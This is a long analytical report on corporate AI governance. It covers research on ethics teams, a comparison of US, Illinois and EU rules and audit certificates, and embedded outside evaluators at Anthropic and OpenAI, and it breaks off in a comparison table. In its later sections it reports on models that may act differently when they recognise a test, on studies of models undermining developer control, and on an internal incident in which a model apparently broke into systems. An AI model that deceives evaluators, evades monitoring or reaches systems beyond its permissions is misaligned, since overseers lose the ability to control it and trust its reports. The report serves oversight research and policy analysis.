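Donig's *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* is gloomier about the same years. Ethics-focused posts fell from 58 percent of "responsible tech" jobs in 2021 to 8 percent in 2025, while technical jobs in compliance grew rapidly. These are shares, so the growth in compliance could account for some of the fall. Companies may now have more routine checks and fewer people whose job is to ask whether the checks are the right ones.

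Ahlawat and colleagues found that legal requirements moved product teams more effectively than anything else. One interviewee said that if a single lawyer thought a regulation required something, that would override any amount of disagreement from executives. But legal pressure also narrowed the work. Another interviewee had worked on explaining AI decisions to users until the team switched to compliance, and felt that the team now served the company instead of those users. Deng and colleagues reviewed studies from finance, health care and human resources and found that companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it.

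Ethics staff who had no law to cite often presented their concerns as product quality issues. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers, and instead offered to help them make a better product. This works for problems that annoy customers. But a product manager told Ahlawat and colleagues that there was "virtually no way" to start work on a fix that would make the product noticeably worse when there was no legal risk. A safeguard against a rare catastrophe could easily go unbuilt too, because most customers would never notice its absence.

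### Do engineers lack power or knowledge?

Researchers disagree about what holds engineers back. Alessia Vlasceanu, a computer scientist, interviewed AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research for a conference paper called *Who Governs the Builders?*. According to the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), the engineers could readily identify risks and describe safeguards they wanted to add, but deadlines, box-ticking and rewards for speed got in the way. Vlasceanu concluded that more intensive training for individual engineers would not solve the problem. The university's announcement omits the number of interviews, and the researchers plan a larger survey to test the findings.

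*Excuses, Excuses*, which draws on earlier studies of AI developers, similarly argues that developers feel responsible for more than their job descriptions cover but lack a community to examine their choices with.

Deng and colleagues found much more evidence of ignorance. More than 120 of their 161 studies described practitioners who lacked expertise or training, including some whose job was responsible AI. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then used the results to argue that the model was fair. In another, participants tried to prevent sex discrimination by deleting sex from the data, although a model can often infer it from the remaining data.

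Both findings can be true, since an engineer may know that an automated decision could be unfair but not know how to test for unfairness. They also correspond to different kinds of decoupling. Horneber (2025), in *Understanding the Implementation of Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Organizations*, reviewed earlier research and concluded that policy–practice and means–ends decoupling both help explain why responsible AI programmes fall short. Under this distinction, launch dates, missing authority and reorganisations mainly cause policy–practice decoupling, while badly chosen measures and untrained testers mainly cause means–ends decoupling.

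The remedies also differ. Giving more authority to a team with the wrong test makes it enforce that test more strictly, while training engineers well does little good if the company consults them three days before launch. A company can also fail in both ways at once. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees described a company-wide blocklist, a crude filter for unwanted content, that the company introduced before public demonstrations of new products. It broke other systems, apparently because nobody had tested it properly, and such a filter doesn't fix the fault in the underlying model.

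Horneber also found that AI practitioners can either drive change or act as "custodians" who hold it back. Ali and Ahlawat and their colleagues mostly interviewed people pushing for change. Engineers who thought an ethics review was a waste of time appear mainly in their colleagues' complaints, and some of these engineers may have been right about a particular review.

### One charter, more than fifty businesses

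A company-wide policy can affect some parts of a company and not others, as Sandholtz found with ISO 9000. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes a year-long assessment of a multinational with more than 50 business units. The company is evidently LVMH, the luxury-goods group, where five of the nine authors work; the other four are at Stanford. The team interviewed staff, collected written answers and read internal documents.

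The group had issued a responsible AI charter that formally applied to every business unit, but it was still developing a way to check compliance. Adoption varied widely and depended heavily on personal relationships and local enthusiasts. Some units measured fairness when they tested a model, while others measured only performance. Head office supplied tools, but teams often couldn't tell which measures suited their product. High-risk projects often had no single route for raising concerns, and units rarely shared lessons from past problems.

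Of these studies, this one comes closest to an outside assessment of a company's AI governance, but the researchers had limited independence and access. The company initiated the assessment, chose which systems to examine and supplied more than half the authors. The researchers had no direct access to code or system data, and they did not measure how well or how fairly the models worked. They presented the project to staff as a learning exercise because they thought people would become defensive if it looked like an audit. This probably made the answers franker but the assessment less independent. Deng and colleagues argue that an evaluation isn't truly independent when the company commissions it and controls its terms.

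In *Striving for Responsible AI*, Thuis and Levina (2025) studied a European telecommunications company for three years. The company had created posts such as governance officer and set up an ethics council, but it also relied on a shared software platform to govern how staff developed AI. Staff often didn't use the platform as the company had intended. Putting a rule into engineers' software therefore doesn't guarantee that they will follow it, which is a reason for caution about the dashboards and registers that compliance vendors sell.

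Surveys cover more companies than interviews do, but in less depth. Bughin (2024), in *Doing versus Saying*, examined large firms around the world and found that only a small minority had extensively implemented responsible AI practices. Social pressure was associated more with designing such programmes than with implementing them, much as Meyer and Rowan would have predicted. Competitive pressure was associated more with implementation. That seems to conflict with the interviews, in which the race to launch was the main obstacle. One possible explanation is that competition rewards practices that also improve the product, such as testing for errors, and discourages those that only delay it.

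According to Deng and colleagues, Bughin surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives, who may not know what their engineers do. An earlier summary, Bughin's *Translating AI Principles Into Industry Practice* (2023), covered 1,500 of the world's largest listed companies and linked heavier AI use and spending to more implementation of AI principles. The AI Company Data Initiative's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), which covers almost 3,000 companies in 11 sectors, reports that many are experimenting with AI faster than they are formalising accountability, skills and oversight. Most of these companies presumably use AI without building frontier models, so the surveys provide little evidence about the developers whose systems carry the most serious risks.

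### Insiders, outsiders and the missing comparison

Almost all of this evidence is what people told researchers. Of the 161 studies in Deng and colleagues' review, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and 28 used surveys. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work, and two ran controlled experiments. Interviews are good at uncovering obstacles that nobody wrote down, but participants can't report decisions they don't know about, such as what a product manager decided after meeting with an ethics worker.

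The review's totals need care for the same reason. More than 120 studies reported that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. That count shows how often researchers hear this complaint, but not what share of companies it applies to. About 80 percent of the studies included participants from the United States, and only nine included anyone from Asia. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of the kind they were reviewing.

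A larger limitation is that most of the research concerns fairness, privacy and explanation in conventional machine learning, such as systems that rank posts or score loan applications. Deng and colleagues found little on generative AI, and called for studies inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Launch pressure probably exists at those companies too. The lack of pass marks may be less of a problem there, because safety frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, though people can still disagree about how to measure those capabilities. Safety teams there may also have more authority than the ethics teams that Ahlawat and colleagues studied in 2023, but these interviews can't show whether they do.

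None of these studies compares outsourced AI governance with in-house governance, and Deng and colleagues describe no such comparison among the 161 they reviewed. Ali and colleagues interviewed some consultants, and five of the people in Ahlawat and colleagues' study were contractors or volunteers, but neither team reported whether engineers listened to these outsiders more or less than to employees.

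The nearest figure comes from a 2022 survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, which Ali and colleagues cite: 80 percent of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. This doesn't show how often companies ignore auditors' advice, because an auditor with just one unimplemented recommendation would be included. Ali and colleagues give no matching figure for in-house ethics staff, many of whom would presumably have said the same.

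## What do current laws and pledges require outsiders to check?

In Ahlawat and colleagues' interviews, legal requirements influenced product teams more than anything else did, so the details of the rules for frontier developers matter. As of early December 2026, most of these rules require a developer to publish safety documents and follow them, but few require an outsider to check that it does. Among American states, only Illinois has made an annual outside audit compulsory, and the first audits are more than a year away.

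A developer can meet some requirements by producing a document, such as a safety framework. Others require staff to follow a process, such as letting an auditor inspect the company's controls every year. A few require an engineering outcome, such as a model that doesn't break into other people's computers or a release that doesn't go ahead.

The table lists the main laws and pledges, then certificates that companies can buy. SOC 2 is an accounting firm's report on a company's controls, and AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents.

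| Instrument and status | What must exist in writing | What the company must do | Who checks, and what they may see | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord: voluntary, signed September 2026 | Roadmap for controls, then minimum standards | Monitor models, fix problems | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee; no terms on access | No stated penalty |
| California's SB 53: in force since January 2026 | Safety framework, report on each new model | Follow the framework, report serious incidents | No compulsory outside check; the state receives incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
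| New York's RAISE Act: in force from January 2027 | Much the same | Much the same | No compulsory outside check | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's safety act: in force from January 2027, audits from 2028 | The same, plus an audit summary and redacted report | The same, plus an annual audit | Independent auditor, with access to necessary materials | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
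| EU code of practice: voluntary, under a binding law | Safety framework, report on each model | Assess and reduce risks, use outside evaluators with exceptions | Evaluators test the model; the EU's AI Office reads the documents | Under the law, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| ISO/IEC 42001: voluntary certificate | Policies, risk and impact assessments | Run and review the management system | Certification body; records and staff interviews | Suspension or loss of the certificate |
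| SOC 2 with AIUC-1: voluntary | Description of the system and its controls | Operate the controls, pass technical tests | Accounting firm and testers; controls and the product | Critical report or loss of the certificate |

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called the accord morally binding, but that it creates no new regulatory requirements. This was deliberate, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the launch to praise the administration's preference for working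 with AI companies over regulating them.

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the four layers of controls and audits that each company promised:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
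- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord leaves much to the company because it sets no thresholds and the auditor checks controls against the company's own intentions. If a developer designs its monitoring system to review one in every thousand actions by an internal agent, and the system does so, the auditor can report that the control is operating as intended. The accord doesn't require the auditor to judge whether one in a thousand is enough. It also sets no terms for what the auditor may see, and the published account of its text mentions reports to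 the board committee but none to the public.

On 3 December, the administration's AI task force and the six companies agreed on the first deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The board committee is also due to meet by 31 January, although the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* commits companies only to "aim" for this.

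None of the dates is a deadline for finishing an audit. A company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract with an audit firm on December 31, before anyone had examined a model. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that there is no deadline for fully implementing the safeguards and no clear penalty for missing the existing dates. The hiring deadline may require little new from Anthropic, which engaged Accenture as an evaluator in September.

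The deadline for auditors also falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards they would presumably check. This gap may be harmless, since a serious audit takes weeks to plan. It would be a problem if companies asked their new auditors to help write the standards, because the auditors would then be checking their own work.

Signatories and officials disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated its goal as already achieved (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord's text says that turning the four layers into law may eventually make sense.

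### California, New York and Illinois

California had already written some of this into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, passed on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature said that it intended to increase transparency and that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking due care.

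The main duties under California law apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than a set amount of computing power. They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to a California Legislature analysis. The requirement to "comply with" the framework is the most important because it makes ignoring one, previously only a broken promise, a violation of state law.

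According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the framework must describe the developer's thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, and how it uses both when deciding whether to deploy a model. It must also cover catastrophic risks from the developer's internal use of its models. On paper, this closes the gap left by a commitment that covers only release.

SB 53 gives outsiders a smaller part. A developer's framework has to describe how it uses third parties to assess risks, and its report on each new model has to disclose whether it used any, but the developer can lawfully report that it used none. The state's attorney general enforces the law and would probably learn of a violation from an incident report or from an employee, since the law also protects whistleblowers.

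This arrangement gives a developer's lawyers a reason to promise little, and frameworks were already vague before developers risked a fine for breaking them. If a framework commits the company to ten attempts per question in its biology tests and the team runs three, the company has violated the law, but it probably wouldn't have if the framework had promised only testing "as appropriate".

The fines are also small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. Delaying a launch would often cost more than the fine. But product teams gave legal requirements considerable weight, so the duty may influence a company more than the fine alone would.

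New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025, and legislators later amended it. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement. OpenAI has endorsed this shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard.

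Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits don't begin until 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the audit requirement as part of a broader shift from disclosure to verification.

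According to the technology vendor Carahsoft, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. DLA Piper (2026) adds that the auditor must have appropriate experience and access to all necessary materials, and must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. These terms are much more specific than the accord's. But the developer still chooses and hires the auditor. Auditors in Gujarat passed many polluting factories under the same arrangement.

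No state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, so the attorney general could presumably demand it in an investigation. But someone would first need a reason to investigate, and the company may have redacted the pages most likely to provide one.

An Illinois audit is aimed at policy–practice decoupling, because the auditor compares the developer's conduct with its published framework. It is less suited to finding means–ends decoupling, because a developer that follows a weak framework exactly should pass.

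### The European code

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lets companies show that they meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. The European Commission's power to enforce the rules for these models begins on 2 August 2026.

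The safety chapter requires signatories to test a model themselves and to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it, with two exceptions. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

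The second exception is reasonable in a field with few evaluators, but companies could come to use it routinely. A company that offers poor terms may attract no suitable applicants, then cite its failed search as evidence that none existed. However, the code requires more access than outsiders often get. After release, signatories should give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of the model, versions with the fewest safeguards, and the model's written reasoning.

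The code also calls for companies to promote a "healthy risk culture". Its examples include leaders who explain the framework to staff, staff who can challenge decisions about risk, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. They also include anonymous surveys showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework.

That survey is the closest thing in these instruments to a check on whether a safety document has reached the engineers. But it is only an example, so a company can comply without running one, and no outsider has to conduct it or see the answers. Understanding is also a fairly low standard, since an engineer could explain every threshold in the framework without ever having received a task that depended on one. It would be more useful to ask engineers when the framework last changed something they were working on.

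The EU's AI Office receives the framework and a report on each model. Under the Act, the Commission can also demand information, arrange its own evaluation of a model, and require a company to reduce a model's risks or withdraw it from the European market. None of the American laws or pledges gives a public body comparable power over a model. The Commission has had these enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how it will use them.

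### What the certificates leave out

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must set up a system for managing AI, which includes writing policies, assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and effects on people, auditing itself and having senior managers review the results. A certification body then examines records and interviews staff, normally returning every year. The company decides which activities the system covers, so a certificate might apply to a customer product but not to the research group that trains the model. The certificate doesn't show that any model is safe or that the company chose sensible thresholds.

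SOC 2 comes from the AICPA, the American accounting profession's institute. An accounting firm reports on controls that protect a service and its customers' data, such as limits on who can log in and rules for approving software changes. In the more demanding version, the accountants test whether the controls existed and whether people followed them over several months. A developer with an excellent SOC 2 report could still have a model that gives useful advice on growing a pathogen, because the accountants do not test for that.

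AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, applies more directly to the product. It comes from AIUC, a start-up that also works on insurance for agents. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the AICPA and AIUC recently announced a joint offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, which includes technical tests of the agent and a retest every quarter. An agent that fails a test may have to change before it can be certified, so certification can affect engineering directly. But the certificate covers a particular agent, not how another company trained the underlying model or what that company's staff do with it internally. Quarterly tests are also infrequent when developers release new models every few weeks.

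### Documents, processes and outcomes

| Instrument | A document exists | A process is followed | An engineering outcome changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Roadmap, minimum standards | Monitoring, internal checks, outside audit, board review | Models stay out of systems they should not enter; the company fixes problems |
| California and New York | Framework, model reports | Following the framework, reporting incidents | Only what the developer's own framework promises |
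| Illinois | The same, plus published audit findings | The same, plus an annual audit | Only what the developer's own framework promises |
| EU code | Framework, model reports | Risk assessment, outside evaluation, promotion of a risk culture | No release while the company judges the risk unacceptable |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, assessments | Internal audit, management review, correction of lapses | None specified |
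| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | Description of controls | Operating the controls, quarterly retests | The agent passes its tests |

A duty to follow a framework governs process, but it can also change outcomes if the framework forbids release above a certain threshold. The same law can therefore have a real effect on one developer's engineering and almost none on another's, depending on what their frameworks require.

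The American instruments do not tie penalties to specific results. The accord sets a definite goal, that models do not enter systems in unintended ways, but nobody can fine a company that misses it. The state laws carry fines but let each developer decide what results to promise. The EU comes closest to combining a specific result with enforcement. Its code directs signatories to hold back a model whose risks they find unacceptable. They set the criteria themselves, but the Commission can act against a model if it disagrees.

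Legislators have sensible reasons for preferring documents and processes. A law that required a model to score below 20 percent on a particular biology test might be out of date within months, and developers could train their models to score badly on it. An auditor can also check a date or a signature much more reliably than a claim that a model is safe. The risk, which Michael Power described, is that companies become easier to audit without becoming safer.

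### Who counts as an auditor?

Avani Desai, the chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, complained in Fortune in November that the accord requires independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Her example is an evaluator who accepts a narrow scope and writes a favourable report, which customers may take as approval of the whole system. The evaluator may even have helped design the controls.

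Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of assessors' work. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, and would probably gain business if developers had to use firms like it. Her description of the gap is still correct, because the accord leaves open matters that the Illinois law at least addresses, such as the auditor's experience and financial interests.

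*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve co-writers (2026), defends California's flexible approach on the grounds that nobody yet knows which methods work. AI changes so quickly that governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early, or expose people to serious harm if they wait. The report therefore favours letting companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. Its contributors have interests too: one co-writer has since joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

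It makes sense to keep rules flexible about testing methods and some auditor qualifications. A rule that only licensed accountants could audit frontier models would exclude METR, while a rule requiring years of experience in testing such models would exclude most audit firms. Desai thinks audits need both kinds of expertise. But the case for flexibility is weak when it comes to independence. Regulators can forbid an auditor from checking controls that it designed, or require it to disclose what else the developer pays it for, without a settled science of AI evaluation. The Carnegie report doesn't defend leaving such matters open, and it calls for California to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment.

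Some rules for auditors already exist. In 2025 ISO published a standard for the bodies that certify AI management systems, though it doesn't cover tests of whether a model is dangerous. Three states have also begun work on rules, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that advised legislators on some of the bills. Besides the Illinois law, California's SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors, and its AB 1405 creates a public register and bans unregistered firms from offering AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license AI auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. If the accord's six signatories keep to its timetable, they will all have hired their auditors by then.

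## How close do outside evaluators get to engineers at leading AI companies?

Two of the accord's six signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI, have already agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators should see some decisions that outsiders used to learn about from documents, if at all. The companies differ a good deal in what evaluators can look at, whom they can talk to and what they can publish.

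### From the finished model to the developer's offices

Questioning a model through an API, the interface that customers' software uses, can show an evaluator that the model can describe how to break into a server, but not which of the developer's own servers it can reach or what staff do when monitoring software raises an alarm.

Apollo Research gives three reasons why testing only the final version of a model isn't enough. Some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses the model internally, often long before release. Many risks depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether monitoring covers every place where staff run it. And a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Apollo argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so final-version testing could not have caught it. Apollo was preparing to become an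 embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But the break-in happened during internal testing, before there was a final version for an outsider to test.

Outside evaluators have moved closer to AI companies' engineers in stages. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside their companies. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents. Charnock and colleagues consider this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

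In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. Working in the building made it easier to ask questions, such as how OpenAI had put together the data they were reading, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first set proved limited. But OpenAI still controlled the evidence, and the investigators couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

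In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

Charnock and colleagues point out that on-site checks are common in banking, nuclear power and meat production. American law gives officials the right to enter those workplaces. AI evaluators are there at the company's invitation, so the terms of that invitation matter much more.

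### What developers and evaluators have to agree

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research institute GovAI, divide those terms into seven questions. They focus on risks from a developer's internal use of AI.

| Question | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and whether models behave as intended |
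| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | Continuously |
| When do they investigate? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms govern the work? | Rules agreed beforehand on access, security, independence and legal protection |
| What does the public learn? | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow limits on redaction |
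| Who hears about serious problems? | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body |

The paper also lists much weaker options, under which a developer could choose when evaluators come, publish nothing about the visit and have no set procedure for serious findings. It mentions exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. Such a clause might persuade a hesitant company to take part, but the company would be most likely to use it when the findings were bad.

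The most important recommendations for engineers cover what happens after a report. The named senior employee would be formally accountable for the company's response. The developer would publish which recommendations it planned to adopt and how, then report on its progress. Evaluators' findings would therefore have an owner inside the company, whereas the ethics staff Ali and colleagues interviewed often couldn't find one for theirs. Evaluators still couldn't stop a training run or a release themselves.

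Developers have reasons to hesitate. Engineers, lawyers and security staff would have to spend time on the arrangements, and evaluators would learn valuable trade secrets. Outsiders can also be a security risk. METR reported in an August notice in its *Updates* that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators who work on company computers in company offices may pose less of a security risk than those who connect from outside.

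Inviting evaluators also carries a legal risk, because a court might order them to hand over what they found. While the scheme is voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by refusing evaluators.

Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping evaluators physically apart from work unrelated to their assessment, since they might overhear something confidential. This would also make casual conversation with employees less likely, and the paper notes that employees may use such conversations to tell on-site evaluators things they have never raised with management. A remark that nobody on the training team reads the safety framework would be better evidence of decoupling than most documents, though a developer may see it as a leak.

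To keep the work focused, Apollo Research recommends in its principles for embedded evaluation that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims, then report publicly. If a developer claims that its monitoring covers every internal agent, for example, the evaluator could pick some agents and look for their monitoring records. This should produce clearer verdicts than a general review, but it could miss a developer's most serious problem if the developer has made no claim about it. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to eventually investigate more widely, partly to find problems that nobody had thought to look for.

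### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators see that information and publish their conclusions.

The six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬's Japanese-language report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). This is close to what Charnock and colleagues recommend. They may still have less access than an engineer on the training team, since a company's own risk assessors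 also depend on what other teams show them.

METR publishes its own results, and Anthropic cannot veto them, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can still require some redactions.

The older terms looked much worse for METR. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under those terms, which let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's feedback and kept its conclusions. But the reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report, so they had little to reveal that the company hadn't already written down.

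The first published result of the closer access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors progress faster.

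The redactions may well be justified, since evidence about how AI speeds up research at Anthropic is bound to contain details of how Anthropic does research. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Still, readers can't check the reasoning. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about it. The right to veto a review is therefore a poor guide to how much the public will learn from it, because evaluators with more access have more to report and the company has more to remove.

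Anthropic's other two evaluators are SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, and Accenture. SecureBio has tested versions of models with fewer safeguards through an API. Anthropic says Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead Accenture's work, which will include attacking models to find their faults, testing safeguards and assessing whether models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation.

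Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive the loss of almost any client. But an investment on that scale gives it a reason to preserve the relationship, which a critical report could put at risk.

Anthropic is also in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Tests will be hard to repeat if most of the evidence stays inside the company.

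### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI chose several outsiders and gave each a narrower task. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo will send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). They will study whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens during internal use and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI says it will provide unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data and records of changes made during training (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

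METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can set its own priorities and decide what to search for, within the agreed access and resources. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of the company's monitoring.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour in a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They will also see selected tests, many transcripts and safety-case documents. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies equipment and workspace.

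Goodfire, a company that studies the calculations inside models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who are supposed to use them to make models safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down.

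Goodfire is therefore probably the least independent of the four, but it may have the most direct influence on engineering. Its findings go straight to people who can change a training run, while a public report reaches them less directly. Such an arrangement could help a company, but outsiders shouldn't count it as an audit.

These tasks cover earlier decisions than most outside testing does. Apollo's question about training concerns the scoring rules and environments that researchers choose months before release, and METR will be able to examine a large run at several points. None of the four is assigned to examine how executives decide whether a model is ready to release.

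#### Talking to staff

The limits on conversation are stricter than those on data. Apollo's team can talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says the evaluators can ask to talk to people it has not already approved. But an engineer with a complaint about a manager might not want the company to know about the conversation.

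Apollo can publish what an employee says in these discussions only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned over lunch that her team had skipped a test on the last two checkpoints, Apollo couldn't publish that on her word alone. It could check the records for the results or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions.

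The rule is defensible because employees can be mistaken about other teams' work, and an evaluator shouldn't publish gossip as a finding. A public refusal would also embarrass OpenAI. But the rule works badly for matters that leave no record, such as a manager's habit of discouraging questions close to a launch, and evaluators need people's accounts most for these matters.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed really able to talk to employees. Access to the messages would raise serious privacy problems, since staff discuss much more than model safety there. It would also let evaluators read engineers' discussions as they make decisions, before anyone prepares an account for outsiders.

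#### Comparing the terms

| Term | METR at Anthropic | The assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Scope | Risks involved in building Anthropic's models | A set topic for each assessor |
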